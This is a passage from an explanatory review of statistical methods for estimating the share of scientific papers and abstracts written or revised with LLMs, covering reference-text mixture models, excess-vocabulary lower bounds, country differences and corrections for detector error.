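Word frequencies fluctuate from one period to the next even without LLMs, and GPT-3.5's revisions add random variation of their own. Geng and Trotta worked out how this noise affects the estimate and concluded that, under their assumptions, it tends to make s too high. The bias is smaller for words that are common and that GPT-3.5 changes by a large percentage. They therefore set a minimum frequency and a minimum change for the words they used, but the best minimums depend on the true share, which is unknown. They dealt with this by choosing the words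 adaptively:

1. Measure how revision changes each word's frequency, using 20,000 abstracts.
2. Take another 10,000 abstracts and blend originals with revised versions, so that the revised share runs from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points.
3. For each of the 11 blends, find the minimums that give the most accurate estimate. This produces 11 lists of words, some of which may be identical.
4. Apply all 11 lists to the real abstracts and average the results.
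5. Keep the three lists whose blends had shares closest to that average, and average their estimates.

For the last period, the estimates were about 35% in computer science, roughly 10% to 20% in astrophysics and condensed matter physics, and much less in mathematics. The estimates for periods before 2023 were close to zero.

Geng and Trotta also tested the word lists on blends from a third set of abstracts. The lists worked well when the test text came from the same prompt. When the prompt was "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper", most estimates were too high, though the errors were small when the share of modified text was low. The researchers think this prompt changed the relevant words more strongly.

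For this reason they call their result "LLM impact" and avoid the word "proportion", and they point out that it could exceed 100%. Suppose p is 1% and light revision raises a word's rate to 3%. If authors had an LLM rewrite every abstract so heavily that the rate reached 5%, the formula would give an impact of 200%.

### Why one estimate is twice the other

Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new paragraphs from outlines, which replaces nearly all of the author's wording. Geng and Trotta's reference text was only lightly revised, which keeps much of that wording, so q is probably closer to p for most words. In the one-word formula, halving the gap between q and p doubles the estimate, so the two figures can differ by a factor of two even if both calculations are correct. Liang and colleagues estimate how much text drafted from outlines would produce the observed shift in vocabulary, while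 Geng and Trotta estimate how much lightly revised text would produce it.

The tests in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* give an idea of how much of the gap this explains. With reference text drafted from outlines, the estimate was about 50% for abstracts that an LLM had restructured. If it rises in a straight line from 2.4% for human text, an estimate of 17.5% corresponds to

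(17.5 − 2.4) / (50 − 2.4) ≈ 32%

restructured text. The choice of reference text could thus account for about 14 of the 17.5 points between the studies, provided that "Revise the following sentences" changes vocabulary about as much as restructuring does.

Matching the dates makes the gap slightly wider. Geng and Trotta's last period runs from mid-October 2023 to early January 2024. Liang and colleagues' estimate was rising by about 1.5 percentage points a month at the time, so it would have been about 14% in late November, the middle of that period. Both studies can be right about that month only if fully revised abstracts score about 36% with Liang and colleagues' method. That is plausible, because 36% is between the scores for proofread and restructured abstracts.

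The difference in units explains almost none of the gap between Liang and colleagues' 17.5% of sentences and Geng and Trotta's 35% of abstracts, because both estimates measure a share of text. If GPT-3.5 revises 35% of computer science abstracts completely, the average frequency of "significant" rises from 0.09 to about 0.12. The average rises by the same amount if GPT-3.5 revises half of the text in 70% of abstracts, so Geng and Trotta's formula gives 35% in both cases. The units would explain the gap if the formula counted abstracts and each author who used an LLM let it modify half of the abstract.

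The choice of words could change the estimate by several percentage points. Geng and Trotta report that "is" and "are" both became more than 10% rarer in arXiv abstracts during 2023. In the four categories, GPT-3.5's revisions reduced "is" by 9% to 16%. Even if the reduction were 16%, a 10% fall would imply that authors had used GPT-3.5 to revise more than 60% of abstracts, far above the final estimate for any category. Authors may have used prompts that remove "is" more thoroughly, or may have begun to avoid it in their own writing. In either case, the revised reference text matches actual usage better for some words than for others.

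### What authors ask LLMs to do

Reference texts are better when they resemble what authors produce with LLMs. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) anonymously surveyed colleagues and students about the prompts they often used to improve their writing. They drew up ten prompts from the answers, including "Improve the following", "Please polish the following text" and "Refine grammar, tone, and readability". They then had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 paragraphs from language-processing papers published in 2022, choosing a prompt at random for each paragraph.

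These prompts are much closer to Geng and Trotta's than to Liang and colleagues'. But the survey covered only improving text, so it could not measure how often people have an LLM write paragraphs from notes. In the spring 2024 survey mentioned earlier, far more researchers had used an LLM to edit a paper than to write a first draft. However, a first draft written by an LLM usually contains more LLM-modified sentences than a paper edited by one, so drafting may account for more of the modified text than those answers suggest.

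If authors use LLMs both to draft and to revise text, neither reference text gives the right share. Suppose LLMs modified 20% of the text, half by drafting it and half by revising it. If the word's rate is 1% in unmodified text (p), 5% in drafted text and 3% in revised text (the two values of q), its overall rate is 1.6%. The drafted reference text then gives an estimate of 15%, and the revised one gives 30%. The true share lies between the two estimates for any mixture of these two uses, but it can exceed both if LLMs edited some of the text more lightly.

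Even among revisions, different requests can change a word's frequency in opposite directions. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) applies several kinds of GPT revision to abstracts that predate ChatGPT. One makes the language more formal and introduces precise scientific terms, another simplifies complex vocabulary, and a third corrects grammar and punctuation. It trains 48 classifiers for different fields and prompts.

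A mixture model that gives each word a single rate q in LLM-revised text averages over the differences between kinds of revision or ignores them. Suppose formal revision raises a word's rate from 1% to 3%, while simplification lowers it to 0.5%. If LLMs revise 20% of the text in each way, the overall rate is 1.3%. A researcher whose reference text contains only formal revisions would estimate the revised share at 15%, when the true figure is 40%. Using many words helps only if the two kinds of revision change the rates of enough of them in similar ways.

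### Changing the model

Different LLMs produce different reference rates from the same prompt. *Beyond Via* compares 11 model versions from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. Each model rewrote the same 2,000 arXiv abstracts from 2022 twice, once with a short prompt that began with Geng and Trotta's request to revise the sentences, and once with a long prompt that asked the model to act as a professional academic editor.

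For most models, the two rewrites of an abstract were more like each other than like the original. The exact prompt used to request a revision therefore seems to matter less than whether an LLM revised the text at all. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception; its short-prompt rewrites stayed closer to the originals.

The newer models generally kept more of the original wording. All else equal, this brings q closer to p, so a newer model's reference text would give a higher estimate for the same abstracts. This may partly explain why the average score in Chen and colleagues' study nearly doubled when they replaced GPT-3.5 with Qwen2.5, although *Beyond Via* did not test Qwen2.5. But for the ICLR 2024 peer reviews, reference text from GPT-4 gave a lower estimate than text from the older GPT-3.5.

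Models also differ in which individual words they favour. All the models in *Beyond Via* except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore", so a rise in that word would count as evidence of LLM text if the reference came from any of those models, but not if it came from GPT-5 nano.

*Beyond Via* estimates the shares of all 11 models, with both prompts, at once, so it does not have to choose a single model. It uses the ratio f/p, so common words do not dominate as they do in Geng and Trotta's formula.

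Using reference texts from several models makes the result less dependent on any one model, but the contribution of each model remains uncertain. Classifiers identified which of two model families had polished an abstract with about 80% to 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 60% with four families. Because the models' styles are similar, the total LLM share should be more reliable than the division among models. The estimated total also depends on which words are used. Estimates from 126 function words, such as "the" and "of", fluctuated more than estimates from 2,741 common words.

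### One human benchmark or many

The human reference texts can distort an estimate as much as the LLM ones. Liang and colleagues measured human word rates separately for each field, but not for each country. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, published in May 2026, examines what happens when countries and fields share one set of human and LLM word rates.

The study divides journal publications into 234 groups, one for each combination of 18 countries or regions and 13 fields. It takes up to 2,000 publications from 2020 in each group, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites their abstracts by outlining each one and then expanding the outline. The study then estimates α for each group twice, once with the pooled benchmark and once with the group's own.

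The pooled benchmark produced the uneven false-positive levels described earlier in publications from 2021, which serve as a placebo test. The level averaged about 17% in the arts, humanities and education and was about as high in economics and management, but it was below 1% in the physical sciences and mathematics. Across all groups, the average was 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points.

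With group-specific benchmarks, the standard deviation of the false-positive level across groups fell to 1.6 points, while the average stayed at roughly 4% to 5%. Separate benchmarks therefore left false positives in place but made their level more nearly equal, as a comparison between groups requires.

Chance alone does not explain the differences between groups. When the study assigned abstracts to groups at random 300 times, the estimates clustered around 3.5%, without the long tail of high values in the real groups. The 20 words most characteristic of the LLM rewrites also varied more between real groups than between random ones, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for 19 of them. About 80% of the variation in these words came from differences between countries within the same field. Fitting a separate model to each field, as Liang and colleagues did, would leave most of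 that variation in place.

For 2025 publications, the pooled benchmark overestimated LLM use in English-speaking countries and, less strongly, in northern and central Europe, and underestimated it in countries such as Russia and Japan. It also overestimated use in economics and management, psychology, the arts and humanities, and computer science, and underestimated it in mathematics and the biomedical, physical and agricultural sciences. These errors are relative to the average group, so they show how a pooled benchmark distorts comparisons between groups, not whether it overstates LLM use worldwide.

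Subtracting each country's false-positive level from before ChatGPT removes most but not all of the distortion. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences in the pooled human text and 5% in the pooled LLM text, and that before ChatGPT American authors used it in 1.36% of sentences and Russian authors in 1%. The false-positive levels are then 9% and 0%, close to the two countries' averages for 2021. If LLMs later write 30% of the text in both countries, the estimates are 36% and 30%. Subtracting the false-positive levels gives 27% and 30%, so Russia now appears to use LLMs more. The American figure is too low because false positives decline as LLM text replaces human text. Dividing the 27% by 91%, which is 100% minus the American false-positive level, corrects it to 30%.

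This bias could affect Liu and colleagues' comparison of biomedical papers, which used the same word rates for all countries. If those rates inflated the 2024 estimate for English-speaking countries, the true gap between English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries was larger than the published 2.2 points.

Holzwarth and colleagues' results support that interpretation. Their method does not need LLM reference texts, and it accounts for how often each group used the marker words before ChatGPT. For 2025, they estimated a document share of 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere. Estimates for individual countries ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea, with China at 82%.

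The difference between a document share and a sentence share is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with Liu and colleagues. If both sets of estimates were accurate and described the same papers, the fraction of modified sentences in assisted papers would have to be about 1.7 times as large for English-speaking countries as for other countries. Authors who write in their first language presumably need less help, so the opposite seems more likely. However, the two studies cover different years, and Holzwarth and colleagues may have underestimated the share for some countries because they used the same marker words for all of them.

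### Whether trends and rankings survive

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* acknowledges that errors can affect the estimated level of LLM use but says "the relative trends remain robust". Its estimates rise similarly when repeated with other models and another prompt. Geng and Trotta likewise say they are more interested in comparisons between fields and over time than in how many people use LLMs.

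The one-word formula partly supports this view. If the human rate p is right but the reference value of q is wrong, every estimate is too high or too low by the same factor, as long as authors keep using LLMs in the same way. A curve that is twice as high as it should be still starts to rise at the right time. No reasonable choice of q could turn the large increase after 2022 into a decline.

The speed of growth is less certain. Liang and colleagues' estimate for computer science grew about half as fast after February 2024 as before. But text restructured by an LLM raises the estimate only about half as much as text generated from bullet points. If most of the LLM text added before February was generated from bullet points and most of the text added afterwards was restructured, the amount of modified text could have kept growing at almost the same rate.

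Ranking fields by their estimates also assumes that LLMs are used in the same way in each field. Suppose a word's rate is 1% in unmodified text. In one field, LLMs revise 30% of the text, and the word's rate in that text rises to 3%. In another, LLMs draft 20% of the text, and the rate there rises to 5%. The word's overall rates are then 1.6% in the first field and 1.8% in the second. Using LLM-drafted text as the reference gives estimates of 15% and 20%, while using LLM-revised text gives 30% and 40%. Both rank the second field higher, although LLMs modified more of the text in the first. Agreement between two reference texts is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is correct.

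A better test is to assume that fields use LLMs as differently as possible and check whether their order changes. In one extreme scenario, computer scientists only generated text from notes, while researchers in electrical engineering and mathematics only had LLMs restructure their drafts. Under that assumption, Liang and colleagues' estimates for September 2024 abstracts, adjusted for each field's November 2022 level and for the results on known text, become about 21% for computer science, 32% for electrical engineering and 11% for mathematics. Computer science stays well ahead of mathematics but falls behind electrical engineering. A much smaller difference in habits would be enough to close the original gap of 4.5 points between computer science and electrical engineering.

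Comparisons between individual texts are even more fragile. Qian and colleagues repeated their analysis of grant abstracts with reference text from Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 2. The new scores correlated strongly with those based on GPT-3.5. Changing how they split and cleaned the text made little difference, with correlations generally above 0.90 across nine alternative procedures.

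One of their main findings nevertheless depended on the reference model. With GPT-3.5, abstracts with higher scores were closer in meaning to recently funded projects, but with Gemini this relationship was not statistically significant. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change the significance, so the two sets of scores must have differed by more than a constant factor. Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was a better match for the tools that applicants used when LLM use first surged in 2023. If so, even the relative scores of individual abstracts depend on how closely the reference model resembles the ones applicants used.

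## Estimates from excess vocabulary

Studies of excess vocabulary need no reference text written by LLMs, so researchers don't have to guess which models and prompts scientists use. They project each word's frequency from the years before ChatGPT and treat any excess over the projection as evidence of LLM use. Most of these studies count documents instead of sentences, so here f is the share of abstracts or papers that contain a word at least once, and p is the share that would contain it if LLMs had never appeared.

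The idea of excess vocabulary comes from research on excess mortality, which compares deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied it to 14.4 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to June 2024 in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. The journal version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), extends the data to the end of 2024, for a total of 15.1 million abstracts.

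### Marker words in PubMed abstracts

Kobak and colleagues projected the 2024 frequency of 26,657 words from their frequencies in 2021 and 2022. They ignored 2023, when LLMs could already have affected the counts. The projection is

p = f₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(f₂₀₂₂ − f₂₀₂₁, 0).

If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.3% in 2022, it is projected to appear in 4.9% in 2024. If its share fell between 2021 and 2022, the projection stays at the 2022 level, which gives a smaller estimated excess than extending the decline would.

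The frequency gap, f − p, is largest for common words. "Potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points and "crucial" one of 3.7. The ratio, f/p, is largest for rare words. "Delves" was 28 times as common as projected, and "underscores" about 14 times.

To check whether such jumps are normal, Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. "Ebola" stood out in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, but no word had a gap above one percentage point until the pandemic, when gaps reached six points. The number of words used unusually often reached 190 in 2021, the highest of the Covid years, and 454 in 2024.

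The excess words from 2024 also differed in kind from those of the Covid years. The researchers sorted the excess words into content words and style words without seeing which year each came from. Those from the Covid years were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir". Those from 2024 included 379 style words, two thirds of them verbs. A new research topic can explain a surge in "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of one that would make "crucial", "notably" and "enhancing" more common at the same time.

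Counting any single word misses most LLM-assisted abstracts, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, had a gap of 13.6 points. A group of ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "insights", had a gap of 13.4 points. They used the average, 13.5%, as a lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts processed with LLMs. In their preprint, which had data for only half of that year, they found gaps of 11.1 and 11.0 points and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 10% of abstracts.

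The two groups share no words, but their gaps are not fully independent because both come from the same abstracts and the same kind of projection. The researchers also picked the ten common words to make their gap as large as possible. For comparison, four Covid words, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus", had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

The gap was about 5 percentage points in the United Kingdom and Australia, 20 in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41 for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true share of LLM-modified abstracts across biomedicine is closer to the highest of these figures, because native English speakers may use LLMs just as often but delete the words that sound unnatural. The gaps could also differ because some groups use LLMs more.

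### Why a frequency gap is a lower bound

If q is now the share of LLM-assisted documents that contain the word, the one-word formula gives

f − p = β(q − p),

where β is the document share. Both q and p lie between 0 and 1, so q − p cannot exceed 1, and β must be at least f − p. The gap misses assisted documents that lack the word, and it also misses those that would have contained it anyway.

Holzwarth and colleagues correct for the documents that would have contained the word anyway. They keep p in the denominator and replace only q, which nobody can observe, with its maximum of 1:

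β ≥ (f − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in a PubMed Central collection, against a projected 33%. The 17-point gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts modified by LLMs. Dividing it by the 67% of abstracts projected to lack the word gives a tighter lower bound of 25%, which would be the true share if every modified abstract contained "these". If only 80% did, the true share would be 0.17/(0.80 − 0.33), or 36%.

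The bound also equals 1 − (1 − f)/(1 − p), the proportional drop in the share of documents without the word. For "these", that share fell from 67% to 50%, a drop of a quarter.

### Lower bounds from full texts

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) used a simpler method on Dimensions, a database that covers all disciplines and allows full-text search of many articles. Gray took 15 marker words from earlier studies and left out words, such as "delve", that authors had begun to avoid after reading that they were signs of ChatGPT.

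The projection assumes that a word's frequency kept growing for two more years at its fastest annual rate up to 2022. "Additionally", for example, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Using the fastest growth instead of the average makes the estimated surplus smaller.

Gray's main estimate counts articles containing at least two of eight words, including "crucial", "valuable" and "pivotal". The projection for 2024 was about 849,000 such articles, but the actual number was 1.58 million, a surplus equal to 12.2% of all articles published that year. Gray's similar calculation for 2023 gave only 1.15% to 1.63%, though it used a different set of words.

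Marker words could also appear in more articles because Dimensions had made more full texts searchable. Gray tested this with "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are not obviously prone to overuse. The surplus was 0.6% for articles with at least one of these words and −0.1% for articles with at least two, so the added full texts explain very little of the rise in marker words.

Incomplete coverage makes the 12% too low. Only about 68% of the articles from 2024 contained "potential", "significant" or "these", although almost every full-length paper in English must use at least one of them. The remaining articles were probably unsearchable or in other languages. If such articles made up 30% of the total, the surplus would be about 17% of the rest. The estimate also depends on the choice of words and formula. For articles with at least one of "additionally", "crucial" and "valuable", the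 same correction and the tighter bound together give about 30%.

Kousha and Thelwall tracked twelve groups of marker words in several databases. Gray reports that they did not estimate an overall share, but that the share of full-text papers containing a form of "underscore" was about 16 percentage points higher than expected in 2024. This gap is larger than the one for Kobak and colleagues' 291 words in abstracts, partly because a full paper has far more room for a marker word.

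### From a bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues (August 2026) try to choose a set of words for which the tighter bound is nearly equal to β. They selected 1,194,287 papers from the 7.1 million in PubMed Central's open-access subset. The most common journals among them were *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*.

Their method uses the 379 style words from the PubMed study and has four steps:

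1. Choose a threshold T and form the set of marker words whose 2024 frequency is below T.
2. Find the share of papers in each year that contain at least one word from the set. Fit a straight line to the shares for 2018 to 2022 and extend it to get p.
3. Calculate (f − p)/(1 − p) for 2025.
4. Repeat for 19 thresholds, discard those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points or a p of at least 99.9%, and keep the threshold with the highest result.

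A small set of rare words misses many assisted papers. For abstracts in December 2025, a set of the 200 rarest markers gave an estimate of only 11%. Adding common words catches more assisted papers, but it also raises p, the share of human-written papers that contain a marker. When nearly every paper would contain a marker even without an LLM, LLM use can raise that share only slightly, and the estimate becomes unstable.

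The highest result usually occurred where f was close to 1. Holzwarth and colleagues reason that q must then also be close to 1, which makes the bound tight enough to use as the estimate. For 2024, this method gave estimates of 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers, compared with 12% to 16% in earlier studies based on frequency gaps.

The table shows the results for December 2025. Each passage is a random excerpt of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

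| Part of the paper | Whole section | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without abstract | 89% | 40% |

An LLM had some part in 89% of the papers, but only 40% of passages from the same papers showed signs of LLM use. If both figures are right, about 45% of the passages in assisted papers show such signs. The share of sentences showing such signs may be below 40%, because one edited sentence can be enough for a passage to count.

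Discussions had the highest figure when whole sections were compared, but were about level with abstracts when passages were compared. Whole sections are harder to compare because they differ in length.

王 (2026) reports in the *China Science Daily* article *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that Kobak at first suspected a calculation error. Other researchers found the result plausible but warned that it might not represent the whole scientific literature. This warning has some basis, since Holzwarth and colleagues excluded papers in other languages, papers behind paywalls and papers with a different structure.

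### Standard errors

The estimate depends on f, which comes from counting papers, and on p, which comes from extending a line. The delta method combines their errors by asking how much a small change in each would change the result. The derivatives of (f − p)/(1 − p) are

1/(1 − p) with respect to f, and −(1 − f)/(1 − p)² with respect to p.

Each derivative has to be squared before it multiplies a variance. If the two errors are independent, then

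Var(β) ≈ Var(f)/(1 − p)² + (1 − f)² Var(p)/(1 − p)⁴.

The variance formula printed in Holzwarth and colleagues' paper leaves the derivatives unsquared, so its second term is negative, which is impossible for a contribution to a variance. The mistake seems to affect only the printed formula, because the paper reports a standard error too large to have come from it. In the country analysis, f for the whole collection in 2025 was 95%, and the estimate of 68% implies a p of about 84%. With these values and about 100,000 papers, the printed formula could not give a standard error above 0.2 points, but the reported one is 2 points.

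With the correct formula, counting error contributes only about 0.4 of those 2 points, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the projection. For the yearly figures, the line is fitted to five data points. If σ is the typical scatter around the line, the standard error of the projection is about 1.4σ for 2023 and 1.9σ for 2025.

Five data points also give a poor estimate of σ, so a 95% interval needs about 3.2 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2. The 77% estimate for full papers in 2025 has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 71% to 83%. Even this range assumes that human word use would have continued along the fitted line.

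### Countries

Holzwarth and colleagues used one set of 251 marker words to compare countries. Some of the results are as follows.

| Country | Papers with a marker, 2022 | Papers with a marker, 2025 | Estimated β, 2025 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% | 2 points |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% | 2 points |
| India | 86% | 96% | 69% | 5 points |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% | 4 points |
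| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% | 4 points |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% | 5 points |
| Australia | 91% | 95% | 31% | 11 points |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% | 7 points |

Before ChatGPT, these marker words were much less common in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from mainly native English-speaking countries. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared, with at least one marker word in 95% of the first group and 96% of the second. Holzwarth and colleagues interpret this as a convergence in style caused by LLMs.

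The estimates for English-speaking countries are the least reliable. If the projected p for the United Kingdom were one percentage point too high or too low, the estimate would change by about 10 points, compared with about 1 point for China. This is because most British papers would have contained a marker word anyway, and LLM use can be detected only in the few that would not. The gap between China and the United Kingdom is far too large for the standard errors to explain, but the order of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States is uncertain.

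### Choosing the highest result

Picking the highest of several estimates tends to favour those with positive random errors. If the estimates from five thresholds had the same true value and independent standard errors of 2 points, the highest would be 2.3 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the word sets overlap, which makes the errors similar. Since Holzwarth and colleagues chose the thresholds with 2025 data, the bias should mainly affect that year's estimate.

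In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) limits this problem by choosing marker words from one half of the journals and measuring their frequency in the other half. The study covers 398,296 Korean abstracts. The resulting lower bound rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in the first eight months of 2026.

Lee also ran the calculation on years before ChatGPT, when the true answer was zero. The gap for a set of words was at most 2.9 points, which is small compared with 33 points. But dividing by 1 − p magnifies such errors. If 80% of documents would contain a marker anyway, a false gap of 2.9 points produces an estimate of 14.5%.

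Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 41.9% for the Korean abstracts in 2025 and 72.1% in 2026, about twice the lower bound in each year. The higher figures may be closer to the truth, depending on whether LLM-assisted abstracts almost always contain a marker and whether authors who use LLMs would otherwise write like everyone else.

### When the bound is not tight

The estimate equals the true share of assisted papers multiplied by (q − p)/(1 − p), where q is the fraction of assisted papers that contain a marker and p is the fraction of human papers that would. The bound is therefore tight only when 1 − q is small compared with 1 − p, and a q close to 1 does not guarantee this. If q is 0.98 and p is 0.90, for example, the factor is 0.08/0.10, and the estimate is only 80% of the true share.

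Holzwarth and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated documents with 500 marker words. The human rates averaged 4%, and the LLM rates were 1.5 to 6 times as high. With 100,000 documents from before LLMs and 100,000 from after, the error was below 2 percentage points for every true share from 0 to 100%.

Estimation is easier in the simulation than with real papers because every assisted document uses the LLM's full word rates and each word appears independently of the others. For example, if 40 marker words each occur in 4% of human documents and 15% of LLM documents, about 20% of human documents contain none of them, compared with only 0.15% of LLM documents. Nearly all LLM documents therefore contain at least one marker, and q is almost exactly 1.

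Now suppose that LLMs assist with every document but edit half of them so lightly that each marker's rate rises only from 4% to 5%. About 13% of the lightly edited documents contain no marker. The estimate is 67%, although the true share is 100%. A lightly edited document counts as roughly a third of an assisted one in this example, so the estimate depends on both how many authors used an LLM and how much the LLM changed.

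Marker words tend to occur in the same papers. infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025), a summary of Kousha and Thelwall's study, reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Some correlation is inevitable when a collection mixes assisted and unassisted papers, but probably not this much. If 52% of papers were assisted, and both words had risen from 4% to 20% of all papers but occurred independently within each group, the correlation between their presence would be only about 0.15. Either the true share of assisted papers was lower or, more plausibly, some assisted papers contain many markers and others very few.

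### Differences between authors

Light editing makes the estimate too low, but differences between authors can make it too high. The tighter bound assumes that authors who use LLMs would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else, but the country results suggest that these authors would have used the words less often.

In an extreme example, half of all authors use an LLM that always adds a marker word. Without the LLM, 20% of their papers would contain such a word, compared with 80% of other authors' papers. The share of all papers containing one is then 50% without LLM use (p) and 90% with it (f). The supposed lower bound is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which exceeds the true share of 50%. The simple gap of 40 points is still a valid lower bound.

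For a collection of several groups of papers, the formula gives a weighted average of the groups' estimates. Each group's weight is its number of papers multiplied by 1 − p, the share that would have had no marker. In 2022, 8% of papers from mainly native English-speaking countries had no marker, compared with 21% of papers from other countries. A paper from the second group therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as one from the first.

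Pooling countries appears to have raised the overall 2025 estimate by about 6 points. The estimates for the two groups were 37% and 72%. Their average is 61% when weighted by number of papers and 67% with the formula's weights. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for the whole collection, using the same marker words, was 68%. The comparison is approximate because the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025 and some papers have no recorded country.

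Differences between sections may have the opposite effect. The average of the December 2025 passage estimates for the four sections, weighted by median section length, is about 49%, but the direct estimate for passages from full papers was 40%. Methods passages would lower the direct estimate if few of them contained marker words before ChatGPT. Each row of the table also used its own threshold, which could explain some of the difference.

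The 89% figure for December 2025 is therefore best read as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, not as a guaranteed minimum. Its agreement with surveys of researchers offers some support.

### Rates per thousand words

Recording only whether a marker appears discards information. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* criticises this approach for giving a 200-word abstract the same weight as a 15,000-word monograph, and for using a single rate per year for human writing even though papers get longer and topics change.

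In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, Siler (2026) scored articles by how often they used 228 marker words whose frequency rose sharply after 2022. The study covers 7.3 million full texts published by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS from 2020 to 2025. Siler estimates that 12% of articles showed LLM influence in 2023 and 57% in 2025.

According to Holzwarth and colleagues, Siler's method compares the distributions of scores before and after 2022, and assumes that human and LLM-influenced articles never have the same score. The scores of the two groups overlap, however. If they overlapped by a fifth and 71% of articles were LLM-influenced, the method would estimate 57%. But a change in human writing would also separate the distributions from before and after 2022, and the method would count that as LLM influence.

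Siler also found that lower-ranked institutions had higher rates of these words than elite universities, and that young for-profit publishers had higher rates than their competitors. Economic development and closeness to English as a main language were among the best predictors of regional differences.

### Whether word counts measure prevalence

Topaz and Bahl object to such inferences in *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants*. According to Lee's summary, they argue that a shift in vocabulary is not enough to determine how many texts involved an LLM, and that researchers should not use it to explain who adopts LLMs.

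The objection is strongest for comparisons between groups. If authors at elite universities remove words like "delve" more carefully, their articles will score lower even if they use LLMs just as often. Siler's results would then partly measure editing habits. A simple lower bound is less affected because it doesn't assume how often LLMs use a word, but it still assumes that LLMs caused the excess.

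Changes in who publishes can also shift vocabulary. *How Did Writing Change At CHI? (2026)*, a study of 44 years of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, separates this effect from changes in writing by following the same authors over time and by examining function words. In Holzwarth and colleagues' data, a sudden 10-point increase in the share of papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority would lower p by about 1.3 points. A projection that missed this change would make the 2025 estimate for the whole collection 2 to 3 points too low.

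Lee tried to calibrate the estimate by having models from three providers write 1,437 abstracts and measuring how often they used the Korean marker words. The result again depends heavily on assumptions about prompts and models. If authors had LLMs draft their abstracts, the 2026 share would be 77% to 97%. If LLMs rewrote existing drafts, it would be 66% to 90%, based on two of the most prominent markers. The light polishing that Lee tested could not have produced the observed vocabulary even if every author had used it.

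## Detectors, surveys and disclosure statements

Researchers can also estimate LLM use without counting words. They can run a detector on each text, ask scientists whether and how they use LLMs, or count the papers whose authors disclose using one. All three methods produce shares of documents or people, not of sentences.

### Correcting a count of flagged texts

The simplest way to use a detector is to report the share of texts it flags. This estimate is biased, because detectors flag some human texts and miss some LLM-assisted ones. Suppose LLMs assisted with 100 of 1,000 abstracts, and a detector flags 80% of the assisted abstracts and 5% of the others. It flags 80 + 45 = 125 abstracts, so the estimate is 12.5% when the true share is 10%.

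Researchers who know both rates can remove the bias with the formula used earlier for scores above a cutoff. If p, q and f are now the shares of human texts, assisted texts and all texts that the detector flags, then

β = (f − p) / (q − p) = (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It has the same form as the one-word mixture estimate, with flagged texts in place of texts that contain the word.

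With these error rates, the uncorrected count is too high when the true share is below 20% and too low when it is above. In a similar example from the Bristol Vaccine Centre's software documentation, the true share is 10% and a test catches 80% of cases, so the errors cancel only if the false-positive rate is about 2.2%. At a true share of 50%, the false-positive rate would have to be 20%. A detector with few false positives therefore undercounts LLM use where it is common.

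The correction depends on accurate values of p and q. The table shows what happens in the example when one of them is wrong.

| True share | Uncorrected count | Corrected, assuming p = 2% instead of 5% | Corrected, assuming q = 95% instead of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 66.7% |

The false-positive rate, p, matters most when few authors use LLMs, but the detection rate, q, matters far more than p when most do. Researchers can find p by running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT, but q is harder to measure because it depends on how authors use LLMs.

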